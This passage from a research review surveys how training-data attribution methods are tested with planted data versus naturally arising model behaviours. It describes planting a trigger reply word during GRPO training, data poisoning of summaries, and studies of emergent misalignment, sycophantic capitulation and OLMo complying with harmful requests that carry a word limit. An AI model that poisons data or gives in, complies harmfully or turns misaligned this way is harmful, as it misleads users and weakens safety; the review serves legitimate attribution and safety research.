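A more direct test is to remove all 50 documents together. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) also argues for scoring groups, because removing one example from billions is unlikely to have a measurable effect. Yu and colleagues don't report removing the whole group for CATT, but the model would almost certainly not learn the function without it, since no other document mentions the function. Their answer key is therefore correct about which group the model learned the fact from, even where it is wrong about the effect of each document alone.

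In simple models, adding up the influence scores of individual examples can give a useful estimate of a group's effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data from logistic regression models. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples. The summed influence usually underestimated the actual effect, but it ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. They also showed theoretically that this need not hold in general.

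Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group. The term is positive when the two examples change the behaviour in similar ways. For example, suppose that removing each document alone raises the loss by 0.001, and that each pair term is 0.0002, counting each ordered pair and each document paired with itself. The formula adds half the sum of the pair terms:

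- for 10 documents, 10 × 0.001 + ½ × 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02
- for 50 documents, 50 × 0.001 + ½ × 2,500 × 0.0002 = 0.30

Simple addition would give only 0.01 and 0.05. The correction predicted retraining results better than plain influence functions did in all six tests, but the largest model tested was a small image classifier.

These methods score a group that someone has already chosen. Finding the right group is much harder, because there are more than 10^100 ways to choose 50 documents from 2,500. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that additive scores avoid this search, since the best group of any size is then the top of the ranking. But they avoid it by ignoring the overlap between documents, which causes the problem.

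Removal tests also give little credit for finding most of a redundant group. If a method finds 49 of the 50 documents, its recall is 0.98, but the remaining document might be enough to teach the fact, and removing the 49 would then appear to have no effect. CATT models trained on a single document per function were 89 per cent accurate, though that document was repeated 200 times, and a single document left in a larger training set would be repeated less often. An experimenter can partly reduce this problem by removing the group in stages and recording when the behaviour disappears.

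Group removal can also test whether the answer key labels distractors correctly. The versions of CATT with and without distractors contain the same fact documents, so comparing them shows the effect of removing every distractor at once. Accuracy was higher without distractors at every N, which supports the decision to count them as wrong answers. But the models with distractors also trained for twice as many steps, and the distractors for other functions taught the model to give other answers, so the comparison can't rule out that the distractors ending in v7 made v7 a more likely answer for f7.

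## A trigger planted during reinforcement learning

In the tests described so far, researchers had the whole training set before training began. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes much of its own training data. The model writes a response, a program or another model gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A rollout is a response together with its reward. A developer may want to know which rollouts caused an unwanted habit. This can be hard to find out because there can be many thousands of rollouts, and the model had already learned from earlier ones when it wrote later ones.

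In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that had caused it. The test software is called BehaviorTrace.

### Groups of rollouts

Nautiyal used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that is now common in training models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. Each response then gets an advantage:

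advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A training step makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the example of a maths problem that a model attempts eight times. The model has no success to imitate if all eight attempts fail, and no failure to avoid if they all succeed.

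### The plant, and whether it causes the behaviour

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model would never have produced this reply by chance, so Nautiyal began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples that paired the two words. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four groups of four responses. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus are the answer key.

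Nautiyal trained the model with three random seeds and tested each version on 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz". The three versions gave the reply word on 20, 8 and 14 of the prompts, although their settings were otherwise identical.

To test whether the boosted rollouts mattered, Nautiyal removed them and retrained the models. Across the three seeds, the retrained models gave the reply word on 7, 3 and 6 fewer of the 20 test prompts. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random made no difference with any seed. A total drop of 16 out of 60, compared with no drop after random removal, is good evidence that the bonus contributed to the behaviour.

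However, this check comes from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training, not from the main experiment. The earlier runs were also done before the integrity checks that later detected one corrupted training run. Nautiyal doesn't report how removing the early boosted rollouts would affect the models in the attribution tests.

The ten warm-up examples, which the answer key leaves out, may also be an important cause. For one seed in the removal check, the model still gave the reply word on about 65 per cent of the test prompts after all the boosted rollouts were removed.

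In the main experiment, the bonus may have had little room to increase the use of the reply word. The bonus period covered a fifth of the training and half of its rollouts were eligible, so at most about 10 per cent of all rollouts could receive the bonus. Between 8.6 and 9.4 per cent did, so about nine in ten eligible rollouts already contained the word. Eligibility was random, so the ineligible rollouts must have contained it about as often. Many groups therefore included some responses that used the word and got the bonus, and others that used it and didn't. GRPO makes the first set more likely and the second less likely, so much of the effect on the word itself would cancel out.

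### Scores for whole training steps

Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step and compared it with the gradient for producing the reply word. To save space, the software compresses each gradient, across all parameters, into 65,536 numbers. An earlier version kept only the gradient values for the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries in the model's token table. None of those entries were for tokens in the trigger, so no method could have found the behaviour in that data.

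The table shows Recall@N for the boosted rollouts. The last column is averaged over the three seeds and covers only the early steps in which the model learned something.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Early steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (cosine or dot product) | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 | 0.46 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 | 0.46 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 | 0.46 |
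| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.46 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.46 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.46 |
| Best possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.57 |

Every attribution method scored more than four times the chance level, but a control that ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without using the target, did as well. The control had the best score with two of the three seeds. The high scores therefore don't show that the attribution methods succeeded.

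Within the early steps, no method did better than a random ranking. Doing better was almost impossible because the 16 rollouts in a step share one gradient, so their scores tie. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only 0.57.

A much simpler rule, ranking all the rollouts from the early steps first in random order, would have beaten every method in the table. Its expected scores with the three seeds are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.43. The attribution methods had mostly detected when the model was learning, and they did this slightly worse than a rule that uses only the step number.

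### Why planting makes the gradients larger

The bonus itself produces the gradient-size signal. Suppose that nothing else affects the rewards in a group of four:

| Boosted rollouts | Rewards | Advantages | Size factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0.43 |
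| 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from a result that Bay and Yearick prove for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G responses in a group are right, the group's update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses. A bonus of 8 gives the same advantages as a bonus of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out more generally that the sum of the squared advantages is the same in every group whose rewards differ, however slightly.

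The gradient of a step therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had any variation in reward. With about 47 per cent of the early rollouts boosted, roughly seven groups in eight would vary. The bonus stopped after step 200, and most of the variation apparently disappeared. Ranking steps by gradient size puts the early ones first, and these contain all the boosted rollouts. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size but also benefits from this difference, since a step with no gradient has no direction to match. Nautiyal relates this to the tendency of high-loss examples to dominate influence scores in supervised training.

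The gap would probably be much smaller in ordinary training, where rewards vary for reasons unrelated to a plant. Bay and Yearick estimate that about 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous on a large set of maths problems, so more than half would have some variation throughout training. Some training systems also discard unanimous groups and sample new ones until the batch is full, as *DAPO* (2025) proposes. Every step would then contain the same number of varied groups, and gradient size would reveal much less about where the planted rollouts were.

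### Scores for single rollouts

Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response to avoid the ties within a step. The training logs did not contain the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal had each model write new groups of responses after 100 steps of GRPO. Nautiyal then measured the probability that a method ranks a response containing the reply word above one from the same group that lacks it. Random scores would give 0.5.

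The model never trained on the new responses, so none of them caused the behaviour. The test therefore measures only whether a method can recognise the kind of response that received the bonus, and a search for "QZXBT" would do that perfectly.

Fluency, the average log-probability the model assigns to a response's tokens, predicted the label at least as well as any gradient method. On 882 pairs of responses from seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721, and the two versions of cosine similarity 0.669 and 0.652. In samples from the other two seeds, fluency scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and the gradient methods scored between about 0.49 and 0.73.

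This happened because the models had almost fully learned the behaviour. Between 82 and 93 per cent of their responses contained the reply word, so the models gave a low probability to responses without it. A method that measures only how typical a response is will therefore appear to detect the trigger. As expected under this explanation, fluency had its lowest score with seed 2, whose model used the reply word least often.

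Nautiyal then removed the effect of fluency in two ways. One was to subtract from each score the part that a straight-line fit to fluency could predict. The other was to build the target from a pair of sentences that differed only in the reply word, so that the gradient for the rest of the sentence would cancel out. These are the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first sample of responses:

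| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, first sample | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient direction, new sample | 0.446 | 0.526 | – |
| Gradient size, first sample | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |
| Gradient size, new sample | 0.667 | 0.581 | – |

Only gradient size identified the responses with the reply word with seed 0, only gradient direction did with seed 1, and both did with seed 2. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it did not do so with any seed. On a second sample of responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer clearly above chance.

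Nautiyal concludes that a single run can't settle whether attribution works here. But the change within seed 1 is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. If the second interval was about as wide as the first, sampling error would often produce a difference of 0.1 between two samples. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference between seeds 0 and 2 as easily. The five scores for direction average 0.54, so there may be a weak signal, but measuring it would take many more responses.

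### The gradient of the reply word alone

One result held with all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient for only the reply word's tokens in each response and compared it with two targets. The first was the gradient for the same word where it occurred in the model's own responses. The second was the gradient for the word when Nautiyal placed it at the start of a reply, where the model did not normally use it.

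| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in its usual context | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Word placed at the start of a reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The figures are cosines, so 0 means the gradients have no direction in common. The gradients matched only when the target came from the right context. With seed 2, the cosine for the artificial target was slightly negative, so a developer who used that target might have ranked the relevant responses last.

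Nautiyal suggests that the signal disappears in the gradient of a whole response because the reply word makes up only a few of its tokens. Yu and colleagues found a similar dilution in documents about invented functions. But the method here compares one use of a word with other uses of the same word, and it doesn't separate the rollouts that taught the behaviour from those that didn't. It also can't yet be applied to a habit such as flattery, which has no particular word to look for. The model uses the same table of numbers to read and write tokens, which may make the gradients for a single word unusually alike.

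All these results come from one small model, one training algorithm and one made-up word. For single rollouts, Nautiyal applied the fluency controls only to cosine similarity, and only after 100 steps of training. The results are enough to show how a method can score well on a planted test for the wrong reason, but not that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally, because Nautiyal never tested TRAK or TracIn in a setup where they could have distinguished one rollout from another.

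### Attribution within one round

Earlier work on attribution in reinforcement learning did not use planted faults. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the model collects a batch of experience and trains on it, then uses its updated weights to collect the next batch. A single record therefore changes both the model's weights and the data the model collects later.

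Hu and colleagues avoid the second effect by explaining only one round at a time, during which the data is fixed. They use TracIn to score each record's influence on either the probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the reward the model will earn. Nautiyal included a baseline modelled on this framework, and it found none of the boosted rollouts in the full ranking. This result is weak evidence about the framework's scores, because the baseline selected only late rollouts and all the boosted ones were early.

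In one of two main checks on their influence scores, Hu and colleagues looked at the records that seemed to do the most harm in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. Many had an advantage with the wrong sign, so training rewarded a bad move or punished a good one. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the advantages with the average results of actual play. This check is useful because the errors arose naturally and the researchers could recognise them without influence scores.

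Hu and colleagues also removed records with negative scores and repeated the round from the same starting weights. Over three seeds in each of several games, this usually improved the agent's results, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made them worse. When they filtered every round, agents needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. For the games, they tried several filtering rates and reported the best for each game, so those gains may be somewhat overstated.

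Later methods rely on the same kind of evidence. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, filter a language model's attempts at reasoning problems and report higher test scores. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, remove rollouts whose gradients oppose the average gradient of their batch. They point out that each rollout is part of that average, so its score includes its own squared gradient size, which is never negative. Gradient size can therefore distort scores here too, even without planted data, and a rollout with a large enough gradient can pass the filter even if it opposes all the others.

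### Better training without accurate scores

A filter can improve training even if its scores are poor estimates of each record's effect. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), several of whom were also on Hu's team, used the linear datamodeling score to test how accurate such scores were. They trained simulated robots for two rounds, then retrained them 32 times without each of 100 random sets of 4,096 records. The retrained robots collected new experience in the second round, so the test included both effects of a record.

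| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF, Liu and colleagues' own method, follows a record's effect through later rounds. It did better than TracIn, but both scored low. Yet when they applied the earlier paper's local filter to HalfCheetah, it matched ordinary training's performance with about 42 per cent less data. Removing records that are harmful on average is evidently much easier than predicting the effect of any particular set.

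TracIn agreed well with leave-one-out retraining when Liu and colleagues measured the effect within a single round and kept the data fixed. Hu and colleagues designed their framework only for this setting and acknowledge that its scores have no clear counterfactual meaning outside it.

For a very simple agent, researchers can compute the exact effect of removing an experience. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained an agent to drive in a simulator by keeping a table of how good each action is in each situation. They logged every update to the table, so they could replay the log with any experience left out. They studied 47 decisions at which the trained agent chose differently from a version that went on to fail. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, or only the penalties for them, made the agent choose the failing action. Removing a single experience was often enough,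 such as one occasion when the car left the road.

Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision. This result is easier to get with a table than with a neural network, because each table entry depends on only a few experiences, whereas every rollout changes the same weights in a network. The replay also keeps all later experiences unchanged, although an agent that had never left the road might have driven differently afterwards and collected different data.

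## Behaviours that nobody planted

Pearson and colleagues found that planted bugs misled software engineers about which fault localization methods would do best on real bugs. Attribution researchers have much less evidence on whether planted data misleads them in the same way. A few studies have tried to trace behaviours that arose from ordinary training data, and three of them also tested the same methods on planted data.

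### Wrong names in news summaries

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that summarise news articles and sometimes include a name that isn't in the article. The paper's method, contrastive error attribution (CEA), starts with a few wrong summaries and a corrected version of each. It trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another copy on the wrong ones. A training example's score is its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second, so examples that support the error score high. A small classifier is then trained to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and it rescores the whole training set.

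For the planted test, they made four name swaps in the training summaries, such as "England" to "China", each affecting between 722 and 2,383 of about 204,000 examples. For the natural test, they used a model trained on New York Times summaries. This model named a person missing from the source text in 18 per cent of its summaries. They removed each method's highest-ranked examples and retrained. The BARTScore method in the table is a form of representation similarity.

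| Method | Planted swaps: average AUPRC | Summaries with absent names, 20,000 examples removed | Same, 50,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 0.93 | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| BM25 | 0.13 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| BARTScore | 0.04 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| TracIn | 0.03 | 17.2% | 17.9% |

The methods ranked in the same order, except that BM25 and BARTScore changed places. These two were close on the natural errors, and BARTScore had beaten BM25 on one of the four planted swaps.

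CEA also did better than TracIn on a second natural problem, factual mistakes in short restaurant descriptions. Removing the training examples that CEA picked cut the error rate from 6.1 to 2.8 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for TracIn. Removing every example that a set of handwritten rules marked as faulty cut the rate to 1.4 per cent.

This is the best evidence that success on planted data can carry over to natural errors. But the natural errors closely resembled the planted ones, because in both, a name in the training summary didn't match the article. An automatic name detector could find about 23,000 such examples in the New York Times data without attribution. CEA also had the corrected summaries, which the other methods lacked. When Ladhak and colleagues gave TracIn the same corrections and a classifier, its AUPRC on one swap rose from 0.02 to 0.87.

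### Harmful requests with a word limit

More recent work studies behaviours that language models learn in post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on general text into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response, and trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

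In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced a behaviour they had noticed while reading logs of real chatbot conversations. OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data and checkpoints, complied with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused a plain request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The checkpoint from before DPO refused both versions.

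To find the cause, they generated 150 prompts that showed the same change. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations on the old model's refusal from those on the new model's response, then averaged these differences across prompts to get a probe. They computed the same kind of difference for every preference pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe. Adding the probe to the old model's activations made it comply with harmful requests only when a formatting instruction was present, so the probe had captured that specific behaviour.

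Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses to 120 real prompts by 63 per cent. The probe did better than both LESS and a language model that rated the toxicity of each response, except at the smallest removal size, where both did better than the probe. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs, instead of deleting the pairs, reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent but slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics.

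The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four ranked worst. The size of the reduction may be partly due to the amount of data removed. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would delete about 37 per cent of the pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the probe's filter. The four ranking methods they tried also each gave a different set of models to drop.

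A reader could recognise the cause of this behaviour in the highest-ranked pairs, where the chosen response complied with a crude or offensive request and the rejected one refused.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same probe method failed on a different behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions and challenged its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned a correct answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards.

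Nothing in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs obviously taught this. Only 11 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen only 11 per cent of the time.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Each pair pushes the student slightly towards the larger model's general manner, apparently including its readiness to give in. A student trained on this half alone gave in 35 per cent of the time, but one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave in 0.6 per cent of the time. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm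 of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy. On its own, this is weak evidence that the cause is diffuse, because a poor ranking would have given the same result. The tests with random subsets are more informative. About 75,000 pairs, less than 30 per cent of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect. The roughly 200,000 pairs left after filtering may therefore be far more than enough to produce it, even if the ranking is good. However, the 75,000 pairs all came from the half of the data with the stronger effect, so removing a random 70 per cent of the whole dataset might still reduce sycophancy somewhat.

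A good ranking can look useless when the cause of a behaviour is spread across many documents. Suppose that 25,000 documents contribute to a behaviour, and that their contributions add up and are normally distributed with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Removing a random tenth of the documents removes 10 per cent of the total, while removing the top tenth from a perfect ranking removes only 13.5 per cent. An experimenter could easily miss this difference in a test of 100 questions. If only 250 documents were responsible, removing the top tenth would remove the whole cause.

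Writing style may also come from many training passages. In the tail-patch tests of *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, further training on the top-ranked passage changed the probability of generated literary text by 98 per cent, and training on the top 20 changed it by 471 per cent. For encyclopedia text, a single passage produced the largest change.

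Researchers disagree about whether preference data is the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that sycophancy is largely established before preference training, which often has little or no further effect. Its benchmarks differ from those Blank and colleagues used, so both results may be correct for the behaviour each measured. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds pressure towards agreement only in parts of the preference data, often where agreeing with the user is appropriate.

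### Villains on the web

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nobody plants this tendency to generalise, although the bad examples themselves are planted. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the tendency in the text used for the models' main training.

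Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and picked out those that became stronger after misaligned fine-tuning. Some of these features could cause misaligned behaviour directly. Strengthening one that responds to "evil assistant" prompts made 62 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. Many of the top documents were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation, or had a mocking tone.

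Vetter and colleagues did not test removal because they didn't have the computing budget to retrain the models without these documents. The models' training data is also unpublished, so they searched a public collection and can't tell whether the models trained on the documents they found. A feature for villains will respond to a story about a villain wherever the feature came from, so the ranking shows which documents resemble the behaviour but doesn't establish whether they caused it.

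They did test the effect of adding the documents. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of them, lightly rewritten as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and in that run 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers. For Gemma 3 27B the highest figure was 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs written from random documents with the same settings. Both the content of the documents and the form in which it was presented therefore affected the rate of misaligned answers.

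### Concept Influence on planted and real data

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI and others, compared four methods on both kinds of data. Their own method changes one part of the influence function. In place of the gradient of a particular answer, it uses the gradient of f_v, the strength of a chosen direction v in the model's activations, such as a direction for "evil":

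score(d) = ∇f_v(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Vector Filter, a much simpler method, takes the dot product of v with the training example's activations, without estimating what training on the example would do. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The other two methods were an ordinary influence function and Projection Difference, which subtracts the activations on the model's own response before taking the dot product.

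The planted tests mixed equal numbers of good and bad examples in four subjects, then removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Concept Influence did best in all four subjects. Vector Filter was competitive when the bad examples were medical advice or extreme opinions, but it sometimes failed completely to find mathematical mistakes.

The real data was OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. The task was to train only on the examples ranked safest. Vector Filter did best overall. A model trained on the 5 per cent it ranked safest scored 67 for following instructions, the same as a model trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3. Concept Influence was slightly worse than the ordinary influence function when very little data was kept, and better when more than 10 per cent was kept.

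The method that failed on one of the planted sets came first on the real data. This is limited evidence of a reversal, because all the "evil" scores on the real data fell within about two points of each other and the two tasks were different. Kowal and colleagues suggest that simple methods work well when the training examples resemble the test questions. This would explain both results, because toxic conversations look much more like "evil" answers than wrong arithmetic does.

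### One set of methods, one plant and seven habits

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, made the most direct comparison. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chats. Each method then removed 6,000 examples before retraining:

| Ranking | Planted examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
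|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation change | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

They then applied these methods to seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B showed after supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 examples. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning towards liberal views, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of each ranking and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, no method reliably did better than removing examples at random. The judge and the probe reduced refusal most.

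Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the training examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

Rosser and Lee think that many of these habits already existed in the model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings out that persona. In support of this, training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced most of the habits, though it did not increase refusal. Refusal returned when the coding data also included the examples that the judge and probe had linked to refusal.

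The planted test let each method remove half of the data, compared with at most a quarter for the natural habits, which made it easier for a reason unrelated to planting. A perfect ranking that removed only 10 per cent of the planted mixture would have left 4,800 of the 6,000 bad examples, or 44 per cent of the remaining data. That is close to the 50 per cent left by random removal, after which most of the misalignment survived, so a perfect method might have looked useless on the planted test too. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model was also a rough substitute for the real one, giving usable assistant-like answers only about half the time.

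### What replaces the answer key

Li and colleagues, who developed RepT, tested it only on planted data because known ground truth is "absent in real-world corpora". Researchers who study natural behaviours have to use other references, each of which can be misleading.

Retraining without the top-ranked examples is the most direct check. If nothing changes, the ranking may be wrong, or the behaviour may have redundant causes. A large change can also mislead. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every other habit too. Comparing the result with random removal doesn't catch this problem, but testing unrelated behaviours does.

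A rule can label the training examples that share the fault, as the name detector did for news summaries. Ladhak and colleagues used the same detector to count errors in the new model's output, so any kind of name it overlooked was missing from both the labels and the results. They found several cases where CEA correctly picked out a faulty example that the detector missed. Using these labels also means assuming that bad outputs come from bad examples. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) reports that tracing unsafe answers directly often fails because long answers draw on both safe and unsafe training data.

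Adding examples, as Vetter and colleagues did, shows how the data can change a finished model, but not that the original model learned the behaviour from that data. A negative result may only mean that the examples were in the wrong format.

Comparing checkpoints identifies the stage of training at which a behaviour appeared. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from its main training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning. Such comparisons help researchers decide where to look, but they can't rank training examples. A stage may also only bring out something the model learned earlier, as Rosser and Lee suspect happened with the habits they studied.

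### Whether the order of methods carries over

No study appears to have compared the order of many attribution methods on matched planted and natural cases, as Pearson and colleagues did for fault localization. The three studies that tested the same methods on both give only a rough picture:

| Study | Order on planted data | Order on natural behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Ladhak and colleagues | CEA, BM25, BARTScore, TracIn | CEA, BARTScore, BM25, TracIn |
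| Kowal and colleagues | Concept Influence first; Vector Filter unreliable | Vector Filter first |
| Rosser and Lee | Judge, probe, activation change, EK-FAC | Refusal: judge and probe best; most other habits: none better than random |

Even the close agreement in the first row is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four methods would agree at least this closely one time in six.

Those who see planted tests as a necessary minimum can point out that failure on a planted test predicted failure on natural data better than success predicted success. TracIn was the worst method on planted names and had almost no effect on real errors. EK-FAC barely beat random removal on the risky financial advice, and it didn't help with the natural habits either. A planted test also makes a negative result on natural data easier to interpret. If none of the methods Rosser and Lee tested had found the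 financial advice, the methods' failure on the natural habits would have shown only that they were bad.

The opposing view is that planted tests favour methods suited to concentrated, distinctive causes. A judge that reads each example will recognise risky financial advice but will find nothing to flag in preference pairs that all look neutral. Planting can also add signals that natural data lacks, as the bonus did in the reinforcement learning experiment, where gradient size alone was as good as attribution for finding the boosted rollouts. A developer who chose a method by its score on such tests might then trust it on a behaviour like sycophancy, where the useful discovery was which models had written the data.

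The evidence supports a limited version of the first view. A method that can't find a concentrated cause closely resembling the behaviour has given no reason to trust it on harder cases. But missing a harder planted fault is a poor reason to reject a method. Vector Filter missed the mathematical mistakes, yet it was the best method for the real conversations. Passing an easy test is also weak evidence that a method will work on a diffuse behaviour, where even a perfect ranking of individual examples may be of little use.

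## Designing a ground-truth test from these cases

The table compares eight of the planted tests described in earlier sections. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Test | Planted data | Did removing the plant end the behaviour? | Baselines and controls | Seeds | Remaining shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladhak and colleagues | Swapped names in news summaries | – | Random, BM25, representation similarity | – | Checking the names in each summary against its article |
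| Jiao and colleagues, safety | Unsafe conversations | Only in part | Representation similarity, safety classifiers | – | Style of the prompts |
| Jiao and colleagues, facts | Answers replaced with a related name | Mostly, but with no random removal for comparison | BM25, representation similarity | – | Similar activations |
| Yu and colleagues | Invented functions and rules | – | BM25, representation similarity | 3 | Names of the functions and properties |
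| Li and colleagues | A trigger that works in one context | Yes | Random, gradient size, representation similarity | 3 | Answers that contradict their explanations |
| Bouadi and colleagues | Artificial tasks of known origin | Performance fell slightly | Random, representation similarity | 4 for random removal | None known, but no test of gradient size |
| Nautiyal | A bonus for a reply word | In part, in an earlier setup | Random, gradient size, fluency | 3 | Searching for the reply word |
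| Rosser and Lee | Risky financial advice | Yes | Random, language model as judge | – | Recognisable subject |

Only two of the eight tests showed that removing the planted data ended the behaviour and that removing random examples left it mostly intact. Three tests included a word search and two included gradient size, but none included both. In most of the eight tests, a program could have found the planted data from the text, without tracing any effect on the model.

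### BehaviorTrace's checklist and the steps it leaves out

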